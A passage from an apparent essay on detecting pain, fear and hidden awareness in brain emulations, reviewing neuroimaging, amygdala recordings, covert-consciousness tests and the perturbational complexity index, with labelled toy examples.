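Neither measure of success includes an independent check on whether the babies were in pain, because none exists. The researchers also didn't give the babies a painless stimulus of equal salience. Harrison and colleagues' result with finger tapping makes a similarity slightly above zero look less impressive than it did in 2020. The study shows that signals from a pinprick reach much the same places in a newborn's brain as in an adult's. This makes pain in newborns more plausible, but the babies' behaviour and the similarity of their nervous systems to those of adults were already better reasons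 to think it likely.

### From simulated spikes to a simulated scan

The weights of the NPS apply to fMRI voxels, and an emulation has simulated neurons instead. To calculate a score for an emulated human brain, its builders would have to imitate the scanner:

1. They divide the emulated brain into voxels and add up the neural activity in each.
2. They convert this activity into the change in blood oxygen that it would have caused in a living brain.
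3. They subtract the signal from a comparison period, such as rest, and align the result with the standard brain map that the weights use.
4. They multiply each voxel's value by its weight and add the results.

The second step is the weakest because an emulation probably has no blood vessels, so its builders must supply a model of them. Duff and colleagues used a blood-flow response measured in newborns, because it differs slightly from the adult one, but nobody has measured such a response for an emulation. If the model makes every response 30 per cent too strong, every score will be 30 per cent too high, and some harmless events will cross the threshold.

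The builders could reduce this problem by scanning the original person first. The volunteer would rate different levels of heat, and also listen to sounds, feel warmth and tap their fingers. The builders would use the painful trials to scale that person's NPS score. They could then repeat only the harmless tasks in the emulation and adjust the blood-flow model until its simulated scans matched the real ones. Harrison and colleagues recommend calibrating the NPS with stimuli that are known to hurt, and this plan would do so without hurting the emulation. But this plan cannot reveal a fault that affects only the pain pathways.

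All this discards most of the detail that makes an emulation easy to inspect. It is still worth doing because the scan weights are supported by thousands of pain ratings from living people, and no comparable set exists for individual human neurons.

### Faults that change the score

The weights assume that each region is in its usual place, does its usual job and responds with its usual strength, or gain. An unfinished emulation may break all three assumptions. Take a toy signature with three locations: the insula with a weight of 0.6, the anterior cingulate with 0.4 and the occipital cortex with −0.5. Let the pain threshold be 1.4, and suppose that the faults do not change what the emulation feels. With invented activity values, the results are:

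| Condition | Insula | Cingulate | Occipital | Score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, no fault | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Pain, no fault | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 0.86 |
| Pain, gain halved everywhere | 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Warmth, seizure in the insula | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Pain, seizure in the occipital cortex | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

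Halving the gain lowers the score below the threshold, so the pain goes undetected. Runaway activity in the insula can make harmless warmth score as pain, while the same fault at the back of the brain can lower the score for real pain below the threshold. A seizure that spread throughout the brain could raise or lower the score, depending on which weighted regions it activated most strongly.

Cosine similarity, which Duff and colleagues used, corrects the first of these errors because it ignores overall gain. But for the same reason, it hardly distinguishes mild warmth from strong pain in this example. It is more useful as a warning. When activity is strong but matches the signature poorly, as in the last row, the score is not good evidence that pain is absent.

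As with the emulated mouse's inflamed ankle, the monitor can also rerun the same seconds without the heat. If the score stays near 2.0, the emulation is producing the pattern without the heat, and the signature cannot show whether that hurts. Epileptic activity in the insula occasionally causes pain in living patients, according to Mouraux and Iannetti, so the builders should not dismiss the alarm just because they have found the fault that caused it.

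## Fear and unpleasantness in amygdala activity

By recording single cells in animals, researchers can distinguish cells that respond to pain from neighbours that respond to something else, which a brain scan cannot do. Some of the best evidence from these recordings comes from the amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain that popular accounts call the fear centre. Certain cells there seem to track how unpleasant a stimulus is, but activity in the amygdala as a whole is a much poorer sign of distress.

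### Pain cells in the mouse amygdala

In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018) studied the basolateral amygdala, a part of the amygdala that helps mark things as good or bad. They gave its neurons a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell, which happens when the cell fires. They then mounted a miniature microscope on each mouse's head to watch about 117 cells at a time in nine freely moving mice. They pricked a hind paw, touched it lightly, or put hot or cold liquid on it, and at other times let the mice drink sugar solution.

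| Stimulus | Share of active cells that responded |
|---|---|
| Painful heat | 15% |
| Painful cold | 13% |
| Pin prick | 13% |
| Light touch | 7% |
| An approach that stopped short of touching | 7% |
| Sugar solution | 18% |

Many of the same cells responded to heat, cold and the pin. These cells, which the researchers called the nociceptive ensemble, made up 24 per cent of the active cells. The mouse reacted more vigorously when a stimulus activated more of the ensemble. Some of these cells also responded to a foul smell, a bitter taste, a loud noise, a puff of air or an electric shock, but about 6 per cent of all the cells responded only to the painful stimuli.

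The pain cells and the sugar cells were mixed in the same tissue. Sugar activated only slightly more cells than heat did, so a scan that added up all the activity might show much the same response to both. Someone monitoring an emulation could tell the two responses apart, provided they knew which cells were which.

### What happened when the cells were silent

The researchers silenced the pain cells to test whether they matter to the mouse. They used mice engineered so that any neuron that fires strongly within a limited time after a drug is given starts to make an artificial receptor. They pricked the paw during that time, so mainly the pain cells made the receptor. The researchers could then quieten those cells whenever they wanted with a second drug that acts on the receptor.

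With the cells silenced, the mice still noticed a prick and pulled the paw away as before, but they attended to the paw less and tried to escape less often. The same happened with heat, although the researchers had labelled the cells using only a pin. The researchers also put mice on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Mice with working pain cells soon learned to avoid both ends, while silenced mice kept visiting them and stayed longer. The silenced mice were as wary of exposed places as the others and still learned to prefer sugar water, so silencing the cells had not made them indifferent to everything.

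This is stronger evidence than a withdrawal reflex, but it does not prove the mice felt better. Corder and colleagues inferred unpleasantness from the mice's behaviour, and they accept that these cells cannot account for the whole experience of pain. *Characterization of a Nociceptive Amygdala-Striatal Neural Circuit for Pain Affect*, a follow-up thesis from Corder's group, traced the signal to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Silencing the pain cells there did not reduce pain behaviour, so other regions probably receive the signal too.

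Human cases conflict. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* describes the patient H.M., who did not find even the strongest heat in a test painful after surgeons removed both amygdalae and some surrounding tissue. But the patient with damage to the insula, cingulate and amygdala could still feel pain. Silencing these cells in an emulation might therefore work as one of Sandberg's virtual painkillers, but its builders could not rely on that effect.

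### Pain cells in a faulty emulation

Corder's group also injured a nerve in the leg of some mice, which makes even light touch painful. The ensemble's response to light touch nearly quadrupled in these mice. Silencing the ensemble made them almost indifferent to a cold floor they otherwise avoided, though their reflexes remained oversensitive.

A fault that made an emulation's sensory pathways overexcitable might have the same effect as the nerve injury. The pain cells would then fire whenever the mouse put a foot on the virtual floor, and each step might hurt. The same activity accompanies painful touch in living mice, but a monitor might dismiss it as a false alarm because nothing harmful had touched the emulated mouse.

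Low activity in the pain ensemble is weak evidence that an animal is comfortable. The nerve injury did not measurably raise the ensemble's activity when nothing was touching the mice, but King's place-preference experiment suggests that rats with a similar injury are in pain even when nothing is touching them.

Runaway activity causes a different problem. Corder and colleagues trained a program to identify which of nine kinds of event had occurred from the pattern of cells that fired, and it could distinguish painful stimuli from merely unpleasant ones. But such a program always picks one of the nine. If most of the amygdala fired at once, as most of the Kenyon cells did in the first version of Minnick and colleagues' fly, the program might confidently classify the pattern as heat or sugar when it resembled neither. A monitor would first need to check that the activity resembles the data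 the program was trained on.

### Lasting activity after an eye puff

Pain cells show how a brain registers something bad, but a bad state often outlasts its cause. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (2025), Kauvar, Richman and colleagues studied how this happens in mice and people. They blew short puffs of air at the eye, and for the people they used a device that eye clinics use to measure eye pressure.

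People and mice both blinked immediately, then kept the eye partly closed for longer. People called the puffs unpleasant. They were also tested under ketamine, a drug that blunts emotion at doses too low to cause unconsciousness. They still blinked and noticed the puffs, but they closed their eyes less afterwards and mostly stopped finding the puffs unpleasant. In mice, the later eye closure built up over a series of eight puffs and faded slowly. The mice were also less interested in a reward for a while, as one would expect if the puffs had put them in a bad mood. Ketamine reduced the later eye closure in mice too.

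The researchers recorded single neurons across the brains of mice, and recorded from people with epilepsy through electrodes already implanted in their brains. In both species, a signal spread through much of the brain almost immediately, and slower activity followed. Ketamine left the fast signal intact but shortened the slower activity. In mice, the slower activity built up with each puff and lasted tens of seconds after the last one.

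Kauvar and colleagues could reproduce this in a model by changing only how quickly the activity faded. A simplified version shows why that is enough. Suppose that each puff adds 1 unit of activity, which then decays with a time constant τ, and that puffs arrive Δ seconds apart. The level just after puff number n is

level = 1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹, where r = e^(−Δ/τ)

With eight puffs, five seconds apart, and invented time constants, the results are:

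| Time constant | After the first puff | After the eighth puff | 20 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (healthy) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 seconds (as if on ketamine) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 60 seconds (fades too slowly) | 1.0 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

The immediate response to the first puff is the same in all three cases, so a monitor who checked only this response would miss the difference. An unfinished emulation could easily have the wrong time constant. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, which carry slow signals between neurons. An emulation with only fast synapses might therefore behave as if it were permanently on ketamine. If connections between regions were too strong, a minor annoyance might leave the emulation in a bad state for minutes.

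The claim of a signature shared across species is reasonable, but only for the time course of the activity. The researchers fitted the weights of the electrodes or neurons separately for each person and mouse, so unlike the Neurologic Pain Signature, this one has no fixed set of weights to apply to an emulation. They also analysed brain recordings from only seven of the 14 patients who had the puffs and a comparable dose of ketamine, namely those whose later eye closure fell on the drug and recovered afterwards. Selecting these patients is a sensible way to study what accompanies the change in eye closure, but it can't show how often the signature would miss a person's distress.

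Lasting activity is not specific to unpleasantness either. Some activity also persisted after mice heard a neutral tone, though more briefly, and ketamine shortened it. The study did not include an equally intense but pleasant stimulus, which would be the most useful comparison for monitoring distress. It also provides little evidence about the amygdala itself, because few of the electrodes were there.

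### Panic without an amygdala

The case for the amygdala as the fear centre rests partly on S.M., a woman whose amygdalae were destroyed by a rare genetic disease. Researchers exposed her to live snakes and spiders, frightening films and a haunted house, and she reported hardly any fear.

In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and two other patients with the disease to breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation. According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"*, the researchers expected no fear, but all three patients were terrified. John Riehl writes in a University of Iowa press release that they gasped and tried to tear off their masks. Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked.

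Carbon dioxide acts directly on the brain as well as on the lungs and blood vessels, so the team later used a simpler test. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) gave two of the patients, identical twins, a drug that makes the heart race much as adrenaline does. Both became anxious, and one had a panic attack. The other twin, unlike every healthy volunteer, felt no breathlessness, which may be why she did not panic.

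An inactive amygdala therefore does not rule out fear, at least when the threat comes from inside the body. A badly built virtual body could send signals of such a threat. For example, if a coding error made the simulated blood chemistry resemble that of suffocation, the emulation might panic with no activity in the amygdala.

An active amygdala is an equally unreliable sign of distress. Janak and Tye (2015), in *From circuits to behaviour in the amygdala*, describe it as essential for processing rewards as well as threats, and it also responds to new things. A monitor who saw the whole structure become active could not tell whether the emulation was frightened, curious or expecting a reward.

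Activity across the whole brain predicts how afraid people say they feel better than activity in the amygdala alone. In *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) showed 67 people frightening pictures in a scanner and asked them to rate their fear from 1 to 5. They then trained a program to predict the ratings from brain activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the ratings when it used the whole brain, and 0.26 when it used only the amygdala. Results were similar in two further groups, one of them scanned on a different machine. Every single region or network they tried predicted the ratings less well than the whole brain.

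### The dispute over defensive circuits and felt fear

These findings bear on a dispute about what the amygdala does. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University, did much of the research that made the amygdala famous. He and others used to call the circuit that detects threats the "fear system", but LeDoux (2014) described this name as "a mistake that has led to much confusion".

LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, argue that two systems respond to threats. Defensive circuits, which are mostly below the cortex and include the amygdala, detect a threat and produce freezing, flight and a racing heart, largely without consciousness. The feeling of fear arises in the cortex, from the same networks that make people conscious of anything else. The defensive circuits affect this feeling only indirectly, for example by arousing the brain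 and body.

They give four reasons. People's reports of how afraid they are correlate poorly with their behaviour and bodily reactions. People without an amygdala can still feel fear. When threatening pictures flash by too quickly for people to see, the amygdala and the body respond, but the people don't feel afraid. The same happens in "blindsight", when people with damage to the visual cortex respond to threats they cannot consciously see.

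In *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, Fanselow and Pennington (2018) reject the separation between the feeling of fear and fearful behaviour. They think that a central fear generator, which includes the amygdala as a major part, produces the feeling, the behaviour and the bodily changes together. S.M. had lost both the feeling and the behaviour when she met the snakes, and the patients who breathed carbon dioxide had both. If separate systems produced the two, damage to one system should have left the other working. Fanselow and Pennington attribute the patients' panic to the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem region that handles the most immediate dangers.

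They explain the responses to unseen pictures by suggesting that a feeling needs a stronger signal from the generator than a bodily reaction does. A brief picture might produce a signal strong enough to make someone sweat but too weak to frighten them. They also know of no case of felt fear without any bodily or behavioural response.

Their reply on the patients is convincing. The carbon dioxide experiment shows that the amygdala is not necessary for fear, but it does not show that feeling and behaviour have separate sources. The results with unseen pictures are harder to interpret, because both theories predict them. To show that the sources are separate, an experiment would have to activate the threat circuit strongly in someone awake and attentive, and find that they felt nothing.

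Brain scans give LeDoux and Pine some support. When Zhou and colleagues applied their fear pattern to people who had learned that a sound or picture might come with a shock, it distinguished the threatening cue from a safe one no better than chance. A pattern trained on such cues distinguished them with 93 per cent accuracy in one group, but did not reliably predict how afraid people felt when looking at frightening pictures. Another study, *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*, found that the amygdala and insula mainly predicted bodily reactions, while parts of the prefrontal cortex mainly predicted reported fear. But waiting for a shock differs from looking at a picture in many ways besides how it feels, so the tasks could explain why the patterns differ. Reported fear and bodily reactions were also generally correlated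 in the second study, as Fanselow and Pennington would expect.

For an emulation, the two theories have different consequences:

| State of the emulation | LeDoux and Pine's theory | Fanselow and Pennington's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Threat circuit active, no working cortex | A defensive response, probably without felt fear | Possibly fear, though part of the normal response is missing |
| Threat circuit weakly active, nothing else changes | No evidence of felt fear | Probably too weak a signal for felt fear |
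| Threat circuit strongly active, virtual body freezes and heart races | Fear only if the cortex represents the danger | Fear |
| Threat circuit silent, cortex represents a danger | Fear is possible | Fear is unlikely unless another part of the generator is active |

The first row matters most for early work, because builders may well run a brainstem and amygdala long before they have a working cortex. This is probably harmless if LeDoux and Pine's theory is right, but it may not be if the other theory is, and nobody can yet rule that theory out. LeDoux and Pine argue that nobody can safely infer an animal's feelings from its defensive behaviour, but they do not deny that animals have feelings. Their argument is a reason to be uncertain about an emulated mouse's feelings, not to ignore its threat circuit.

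The last row applies mainly to people. LeDoux and Pine point out that humans also fear death or a meaningless life, and that these fears can arise without a predator. A person who woke up as an emulation and understood what had happened might be very frightened by the thought alone. If their theory is right, a monitor that measured only amygdala activity could miss this fear.

Fanselow and Pennington also give practical advice that applies whoever is right. They recommend using several measures at once, since many things besides danger can make a heart race or an animal stand still, and measuring how each one changes when a threat appears. Both precautions are especially sensible in an emulation, where a fault could hold any one measure permanently high or low.

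### Finding the cells in an emulation

The pain cells in the mouse amygdala are not labelled by function, so Corder and colleagues identified them by what they responded to, separately in each mouse. The cells have no fixed position, so a monitor could not use their locations in one brain to find them in another. The obvious way to find them in an emulated mouse is to prick its virtual paw and see which cells fire, but if the mouse can suffer, this test would cause the pain that the monitor is meant to detect.

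Identifying the pain cells might require little harm. Cells labelled by their response to a pinprick also mattered for heat, so the builders might not need to burn or freeze the mouse. They could save the mouse's state, prick it a few times and analyse the recording for as long as they like. But in a malfunctioning emulation, the wrong cells may respond. If the injury signal never reaches the amygdala, the monitor will detect no pain cells, and if excitation is too strong, nearly every cell will seem to be one.

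Researchers could instead identify the cells in the living animal before the scan and then match them to cells in the wiring map. The pin pricks would then be given to the mouse, which undoubtedly feels pain, rather than to the emulation. This would also show whether the emulation's pain cells respond as the originals did. However, the microscope covers only a small part of the amygdala, and the cells' responses change over time. Of the cells that the researchers followed across days, 11 per cent kept their response to painful stimuli for more than a week, less than half the share that belonged to the ensemble in a single session. The scan would therefore have to follow soon after the recording.

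A genetic tag might label more cells. The method that put an artificial receptor into the pain cells could in principle also add a visible marker. This would require engineered mice and a scan that can detect the marker along with the wiring, and it could not be done in human volunteers.

The remaining possibility is to recognise the pain cells by which genes they use. They tend to use *Rspo2*, which marks amygdala neurons that respond to bad things, and not *Ppp1r1b*, which marks those that respond to good ones. An ordinary electron microscope scan shows the shapes and connections of cells but not which genes they use. Even with that information, *Rspo2* would pick out cells that respond to unpleasant things in general, which might suit a distress monitor but would not identify pain. In 2024 *A nociceptive amygdala-striatal pathway for chronic pain aversion* still described the molecular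 signatures of the pain cells as poorly understood, and set out to find better ones by sequencing the RNA of individual cells.

Any label describes what a cell did in the original brain. If the emulation has lost the connections that gave the cell that role, the cell will keep its label, but its firing will no longer mean anything. The direct test is to silence the labelled cells in one copy of the mouse, prick both copies with a pin, and see whether the copy with the silenced cells still pulls its paw away but no longer tries to escape. This would repeat the experiment on living mice almost exactly, and it would need at least one copy that can still feel the pin.

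## Unresponsive patients who were aware

An emulation that never moves or speaks may be unconscious, or it may be conscious and unable to show it. Neurologists face the same question with some brain-injured patients. In 1994 an American task force stated that people in a persistent vegetative state, who are awake at times but show no sign of awareness, are "unaware and insensate" (Hawkins 2026, *Can she hear me?*). Researchers have since found covert awareness, meaning consciousness without any outward response, in some of these patients, and have learned roughly how often their tests miss it.

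### Imagining tennis

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman whom doctors had judged vegetative after a car accident. While scanning her brain with fMRI, they asked her at different times to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. The tennis request activated an area that helps plan movements, and the house request activated areas that process information about places. Her scans looked just like those of healthy volunteers.

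Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the patient's brain activity automatically. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted for 30 seconds, until they told her to rest, whereas an automatic response to a word fades within a few seconds. The reply is convincing, because to sustain the activity that long she would have had to understand the request, remember it and keep following it.

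In 2010 a team that included Owen tested 54 patients, and five could do these tasks. One was a young man nobody had been able to communicate with at the bedside. He used the tasks to answer questions about his life, imagining tennis for "yes" and his house for "no". He answered five of six questions correctly, including whether his father's name was Alexander. His scan showed no clear answer to the sixth.

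Researchers can use the same code to ask about distress. In 2012 Owen's team asked Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had considered vegetative for over a decade, whether he was in pain. His scan indicated that he was not.

### How much the test misses

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far. Six centres gave 353 brain-injured adults tasks such as imagining tennis or imagining opening and closing a hand, and looked for a response with fMRI, EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25 per cent) followed them covertly.

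The 241 patients included people who already showed some awareness, for example by following a moving object with their eyes. They made up about half of the 60 who passed. The paper's percentages imply that about 28 of 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state passed, or one in five. People often apply the higher overall figure to vegetative patients, as Hawkins does.

The results for the other 112 patients are more useful to someone designing a monitor. These patients could visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly, so they were undoubtedly aware. Only 43 of them passed the test, which gives it a sensitivity of 38 per cent.

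If the test is equally insensitive in patients who cannot respond visibly, and raises no false alarms, then

share who can follow commands = share who pass / sensitivity = 25% / 38% ≈ 65%

In earlier tests, 70 to 100 per cent of healthy volunteers passed. If covertly aware patients passed at the same rate, the true share who were aware would be only 25 to 36 per cent. Patients whose injuries affect little besides movement might pass that often, but fewer than 38 per cent of those with widespread damage might pass. The quarter is therefore best read as a minimum for the patients in this study. It may not apply to patients elsewhere, because the share who passed ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres and everyone in the study had reached a specialised hospital.

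Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. The tasks require minutes of attention, whereas a bedside command takes a moment. The centres also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false alarms, and a patient's alertness can change from hour to hour. Agreement between fMRI and EEG was barely better than chance, so a patient who fails one may well pass the other.

Hawkins describes a woman who failed a similar test, later recovered, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it. A failed test is therefore very weak evidence that the patient is unaware.

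### Squeezing a hand under anaesthesia

Surgical patients can also be aware without being able to show it, because anaesthetists often give them a drug that paralyses the muscles. *General Anesthesia*, a review of what anaesthesia reveals about consciousness, describes the isolated forearm technique for detecting this awareness. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm before giving the paralysing drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so a patient who is aware can still squeeze a hand when asked.

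In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and colleagues tested 260 adults just after doctors put a breathing tube down their throats. Twelve, or 4.6 per cent, squeezed a hand when asked, and five of the twelve squeezed again to signal pain. Earlier studies had suggested that as many as 37 per cent of patients might respond after a painful stimulus.

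Richard Lennertz and colleagues later tested 338 people aged 18 to 40 and found that 37, or 11 per cent, responded. About half of the 37 indicated they were in pain, according to Medical Brief. A few of the responses may have been chance movements, since four people moved only after a nonsense sentence, compared with 13 who moved only after the real command.

None of the patients in either study remembered any of this. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports this for the younger group, and Sanders and colleagues questioned 253 of their patients after surgery. Asking patients afterwards would have missed every case. The same could easily happen with an emulation. If its synapses cannot change, it may form no lasting memories, and if the builders restore it to a state saved before a test, it will remember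 nothing of the test. Calm behaviour afterwards is therefore no evidence about what the emulation went through during the test.

The usual monitors would not have reliably identified these patients either. Many operating theatres use a device that turns the EEG into a single number for the depth of anaesthesia. In Sanders's study, the average after intubation was 52 for patients who responded and 43 for those who did not, but both groups varied so much that no threshold would have separated them. *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia* (Gaskell, Hight and colleagues, 2017) found that patients could also respond while their EEG showed a pattern typical of anaesthesia.

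Signs of bodily stress, such as a racing heart, did better. Half of the responders showed them, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others. In a group of 260, a monitor using these signs would correctly flag about six responders, miss another six, and falsely flag about six other patients. To use these signs in an emulation, a monitor would need the emulation to have a virtual body with a working heart.

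### The perturbational complexity index

Imagining tennis and squeezing a hand both require a subject who can hear, understand and cooperate. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) requires none of these. Adenauer Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They started from the idea that in a conscious brain the parts of the cortex influence one another but do not all do the same thing. To measure this, they disturb the cortex and see how complicated its reaction is:

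1. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and makes a current flow in a small area of cortex.
2. EEG electrodes record the brain's reaction over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse, typically more than 100 times, and average the recordings to reduce noise.
3. Software estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals. It fills in a grid with a row for each location and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and 0 elsewhere.
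4. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many different pieces it needs to rebuild the grid.
5. The researchers divide this count by roughly what a random grid with the same share of 1s would need.

The calculation is

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here c is the number of pieces, L is the number of cells in the grid and p is the share of cells that contain a 1. For example, the single row 0101010101010101 splits into only three pieces (0, 1, and then a repeat of what came before). The row 0110100010111001 has as many 1s but splits into seven pieces, because it repeats less.

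A brain gets a low score if its reaction stays close to where the pulse arrived, or if the reaction spreads widely but is much the same everywhere. One volunteer showed both patterns while asleep. An ordinary pulse caused a small local reaction and a score of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a large wave across the cortex, but the wave was so uniform that the score was only 0.23. When the volunteer was awake, the ordinary pulse gave a score of 0.51.

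The scores of the different groups hardly overlapped, except where one would expect them to:

| State | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Lightly sedated | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation or anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in, meaning aware but almost completely paralysed (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |

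*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) set a threshold for the index by testing 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious cases from the unconscious ones without error. When the researchers applied this cutoff to patients, 36 of 38 who were minimally conscious scored above it, as did 9 of 43 who were vegetative. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020), by a separate group, reported similar results, with 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative ones above the cutoff. The index is therefore much more sensitive than the imagery tasks, at least in patients who show some awareness. The high scores in vegetative patients may be covert awareness or false alarms, and there was no independent way to check.

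The benchmark is weakened by its reliance on what people said after they woke up, because the forearm studies show that people can be aware and then forget. Some of those counted as unconscious may have had experiences they could not recall. Casali's anaesthetised volunteers did not respond even to mild shaking, so most of them were probably in a deeper state than the surgical patients who squeezed a hand, but this does not rule out experiences they later forgot.

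The index also tests only part of the brain. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* that the pulse acts mainly on the surface of the cortex and hardly reaches deep structures, and that a pulse over badly damaged cortex may cause no reaction. A low score from such a site reflects the damage under the coil and is only weak evidence about the rest of the brain.

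### Islands of awareness

In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", pieces of brain that are conscious but receive nothing from the senses and cannot control any muscles. One candidate is the diseased half of the cortex after a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut its connections to the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient recovers and talks using the other half, but there is no way to question the isolated half.

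The three worked on *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), which compared EEG recordings from ten awake children before and after such an operation. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back in the other three. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced slow waves, fewer than two a second, of the kind that dominate deep sleep. Its balance between slow and fast activity was also typical of deep sleep, while the connected side showed activity typical of wakefulness. This difference was still present up to three years after the operation.

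In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) used fMRI to look for the default-mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. They found it in the eight isolated hemispheres that had enough healthy tissue to analyse. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but Bauer and colleagues consider the network necessary for consciousness, not sufficient.

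The two results are compatible because, as Colombo and colleagues point out, the network also persists in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Finding it is therefore only weak evidence that an isolated hemisphere is aware. The slow waves are better evidence that it is not aware, but they do not prove it. When researchers wake people from the deepest sleep, about 70 per cent report no experience, but the rest report some. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be fully awake while their EEG shows strong slow waves. Colombo and colleagues suggest testing the isolated cortex with magnetic pulses next.

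These hemispheres are a good guide to how an emulated cortex would behave if builders ran it on its own. Colombo and colleagues think the slow waves appear mainly because the cortex has lost the input from deeper structures that normally keeps it awake. An accurate copy of a cortex without that input should therefore fall into slow waves. If it looks awake, either the model has a fault or something in it is replacing the missing input, and the builders should find out which before they continue. They could also leave the waking input out on purpose while they fix other problems. That would probably reduce the risk of distress, but not the risk of distress from the fear circuits below the cortex that Fanselow and Pennington describe.

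A wiring error could also create an island inside an otherwise complete emulation. Software can search the wiring map for regions with no route to any muscle, which is much easier than finding them by watching behaviour. A monitor would need to check the activity of each of these regions separately, since an average over the whole brain could hide one that was awake.

### Testing a silent emulation

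Suppose an emulated human brain is running but its virtual body does not move or speak. If the volunteer did the tennis and house tasks in a scanner before the brain was preserved, the builders can play the same requests to the emulation and compare its activity with the volunteer's. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, simulating 30 seconds of imagined tennis would take an hour.

The builders can also run better controls than Owen had. They can restart the emulation from the same saved state each time and ask it to imagine tennis, play it a sentence that merely mentions tennis, or make the request in a language that the volunteer did not know. If only the first of these produces activity that lasts until the emulation hears the word "rest", the emulation has very probably understood and cooperated, and the builders can then ask it whether it is in pain.

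If the emulation fails to follow a request, its builders can trace how far the request got. For example, the simulated ear might work, but the language areas might respond the same way to speech and noise. The builders would then know what to repair, but the emulation could still be aware, just as a deaf patient can be.

The forearm technique suggests another precaution, getting one output working before anything else. The builders could stimulate the cells that control a finger, confirm that the virtual finger moves, and only then switch on the senses. They could then ask the emulation to move the finger, even if the rest of the body wasn't working.

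Most of this is useless for animals:

| Method | Emulated person | Emulated mouse | Emulated fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining tennis | Yes, if hearing and language work | No; a mouse cannot take the instruction | No |
| Squeezing a hand | Yes, if one output works | No; a trained movement could be a habit | No |
| Complexity index | Yes, after recalibration | Perhaps; versions exist for living rodents with implanted electrodes | No; a fly has no cortex and no known threshold |
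| Slow waves | Yes, as weak evidence of unconsciousness | Yes, with the same weakness | Uncertain |

For an emulated mouse, this leaves measures that nobody has been able to check against an animal's own account of whether it was conscious.

### Whether the complexity score means anything in software

The cutoff of 0.31 depends on how noisy EEG recordings are. In an emulation, the builders could run the same 300 milliseconds twice, with and without the pulse, and every difference between the runs would be an effect of the pulse. Even a spike a fraction of a millisecond early would count. The grid would fill up with 1s that no scalp electrode could have detected, so its score would have no known relation to 0.31. To use the human threshold, the builders would have to simulate the electrodes and their noise, and process the signals exactly as Casali's team did.

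Malfunctions can raise or lower the score. If inhibition is too strong, the reaction to the pulse dies out nearby and the score is low. Runaway excitation may also lower it, because a brain that is already firing everywhere can't react much more. But a network with the wrong connections could react in a widespread, varied way and score high. The index has distinguished conscious human brains from unconscious ones, but nobody has tested whether it can distinguish a brain from a scrambled network unlike any person's.

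Giulio Tononi helped invent the index, which was partly inspired by his integrated information theory. According to that theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects inside the hardware, so an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Anyone who trusts the index because of this theory should therefore ignore a high score in an emulation. A functionalist can take the score more seriously, but mainly as a sign that the emulation reacts as the original brain did. If the volunteer scored 0.55 when awake and the emulation scores 0.2, the emulation is not yet working like an awake person.

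### From awareness to distress

Owen's patient had been an ordinary conscious adult until her accident, so it was reasonable to think she might still be conscious. The same reasoning applies to some extent to an emulation of a whole adult brain, because it copies a brain that once supported a normal mind. It applies less to a half-built emulation, which may never have had a mind.

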